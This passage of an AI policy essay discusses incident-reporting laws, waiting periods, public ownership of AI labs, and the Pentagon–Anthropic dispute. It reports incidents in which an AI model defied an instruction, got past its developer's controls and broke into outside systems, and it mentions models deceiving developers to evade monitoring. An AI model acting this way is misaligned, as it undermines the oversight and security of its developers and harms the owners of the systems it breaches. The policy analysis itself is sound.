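- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

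This law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the break-in could qualify only as deception. The GitHub incident is a better candidate for that, because the model defied an instruction and got past OpenAI's controls. But hacking through a barrier isn't always deceptive, and OpenAI would have made the initial judgement about whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that the Hugging Face break-in seemingly didn't qualify under any of the three state laws, even though it may be the most striking AI security incident so far.

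Under the same definition, if a spy copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, the company would not have to report it to California until somebody was hurt.

The EU's code comes closer, because its signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days. The code's examples include cyberattacks and models that copy their own weights elsewhere. But the AI Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers an unreleased model, or a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that only testers used. Any report would have gone to the EU's AI Office rather than the public. If the Hugging Face database contained personal data, privacy law might have required a notice, but mainly from Hugging Face.

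So probably no law required OpenAI to tell the public about either incident. It may have described them in its quarterly summary to California, but that summary is confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made these summaries public, but companies got that requirement removed. One adviser in the state's emergency services office reviews them and can do little about a bad one except alert the attorney general.

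OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the GitHub incident when no law required it to. But it did so at least ten weeks after the incident, and two months after celebrating the same model's achievements in mathematics. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, officials would have learned of the incident roughly eight weeks sooner. Other developers might have used that time to check whether their own models could escape in the same way.

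Legislators could fix this by requiring companies to report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, even if no one is hurt. This low threshold would produce more reports, but companies might investigate less if each finding could lead to a fine. American aviation addresses this problem through a confidential reporting programme that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots who report their own mistakes to it usually avoid a penalty for unintentional violations. A similar programme for AI could collect near misses while still fining companies that hid them.

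### Rules that bind every developer

Amodei wants a stricter law than any of these. On 30 November he called for independent audits, embedded evaluators and compulsory risk assessments of internal training runs. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, according to Nolan.

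The difference between those figures gives a rough idea of how much law could change. Anthropic is willing to wait alone for between a sixth and a quarter of the time it thinks everyone should wait. A 90-day delay would use up a three-month lead if Anthropic's rivals kept going, but none of it if they had to wait too.

A mandatory waiting period works only for rivals that the law can reach. A Chinese developer would not have to obey an American waiting period, and it would gain most from the delay if it could also steal the unreleased model. So it would make sense to require strong protection of the weights before, or along with, a long wait. Established companies may also ask for rules that they can afford and newcomers can't. That is a good reason to limit the strictest duties to the largest developers, as California does, but not a reason to leave those developers unregulated.

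### The case for a public project

Even under good rules, a company still decides how to comply, and it makes that decision while needing revenue to pay its suppliers. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected the US government to end up running the most advanced AI work, because he didn't think a start-up could be trusted to handle superintelligence. The case for government control has become stronger as the models have become more useful to intelligence agencies and the military.

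A government would bear many of the losses that a company can ignore. In the earlier security example, an owner that counted everyone's losses would spend more than twice as much on protection. A government could hold back a model for a year without missing a payment to Broadcom or disappointing shareholders. It knows more than any company about what foreign spies can do, and it could be the customer that highly secure data centres currently lack. If it replaced several competing developers with one project, thieves would have fewer places to attack, and American companies would stop racing each other.

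Under public ownership, the government might race another government instead of rival firms, and officials afraid of losing to China could cut the same corners as executives afraid of losing to OpenAI. Officials also don't personally pay for a theft. They answer to voters, but voters, like customers, can punish only the failures they hear about, and a government can classify its failures.

The Manhattan Project, the US government program that built the first atomic bombs, shows that secrecy can leave elected politicians uninformed and still fail to stop a spy. Harry Truman learned the project's details only after he became president in April 1945, although he had been vice president for almost three months. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

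A public project would probably be slower than a private one. Many leading researchers are foreign citizens who would struggle to get security clearances, and civil service salaries can't compete with shares in a company worth more than $1 trillion. Anthropic's compute bills alone will soon average more than four times NASA's budget, and Congress would have to approve spending on that scale every year. For someone who thinks AI is moving too fast, a slower project is an advantage, as long as less careful developers elsewhere don't take the lead.

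The most serious objection is that a public project would concentrate power. A government that wants to use a frontier model to spy on its own citizens now needs a company to supply one, and the company can refuse. Public ownership would remove that obstacle. Some of the danger comes from having a single project, which public ownership does not require. The US government founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos. The government owns both laboratories, contractors run them, and each laboratory reviews the other's work. Two public AI laboratories could check each other's safety claims, but both would still answer to the same president.

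### The Pentagon and Claude

A dispute over Claude has tested whether a company can refuse government demands. The US military was using the model, and the government wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

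Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions. A federal court in California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

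In Hart's terms, the two sides were fighting over the residual control right. Nobody can list every future military use of a model in a contract. "Any lawful purpose" would give the government the final say over all of them, while Anthropic's conditions would leave some decisions to the company. Because the government did not own Anthropic, it could not dismiss the people who refused. It could only stop buying from the company and press others to do the same. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, and that the dispute could cause the company "significant reputational harm" even if it wins.

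The government can reasonably argue that a general can't depend on a supplier who might object in the middle of a war. Unlike a president, Anthropic's founders and trustees can't be voted out. Anthropic can reply that sellers often attach conditions and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. The case for the designation is weaker than the case for switching suppliers, because a designation that also drives away other customers punishes a company for its terms.

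The dispute also weakens the assumption that a government would be more cautious than a company. In February officials wanted fewer limits on Claude, and in June they wanted more on Fable 5. They may have been right both times, but a public owner would have removed the limits on surveillance and weapons without a lawsuit or a public argument. Anthropic seems to expect further conflict, since *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its views on safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action".

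### How much control would cost

The US government might be able to take over Anthropic without paying for the whole company. The Constitution lets it seize private property for public use if it pays just compensation. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the example of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could control the company by buying all the shares for $200 million or 51% of them for $102 million.

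At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking, 51% of its ordinary shares would have cost $714 billion, and the founders could still have used their special share to outvote the buyer. That special share and the trust's share together control the company, and neither has any claim on its profits. The government could try to seize only those two shares. Nobody knows how a court would value them, but if it valued them at 2% of the company, they would cost $28 billion.

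Porcaro thinks this kind of government takeover is unlikely to happen soon. Courts might be sceptical, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills without approval from Congress. Engineers might also leave, as those at OpenAI threatened to in 2023, and the government would become responsible for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute bills. But the founders' protection against shareholders makes such a takeover cheaper.

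The government can take a stake in a company without taking full control. In 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel, took no board seat, and promised to vote with the board on most matters. It also obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives it no share of the profits but lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in a frontier developer could let the government block the sale of the company's weights or the release of a model that had failed an official test. If the share carried only those vetoes, the government could not use it to make the company drop its limits on surveillance.

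A share that carries a veto over company decisions would do little for everyday security. A company can hire too few guards, or leave an old copy of its model weights on an ordinary server, without asking anyone for approval, so the shareholder would have nothing to veto. Preventing such lapses would take a minimum security standard, inspectors, and fines larger than the cost of the guards.
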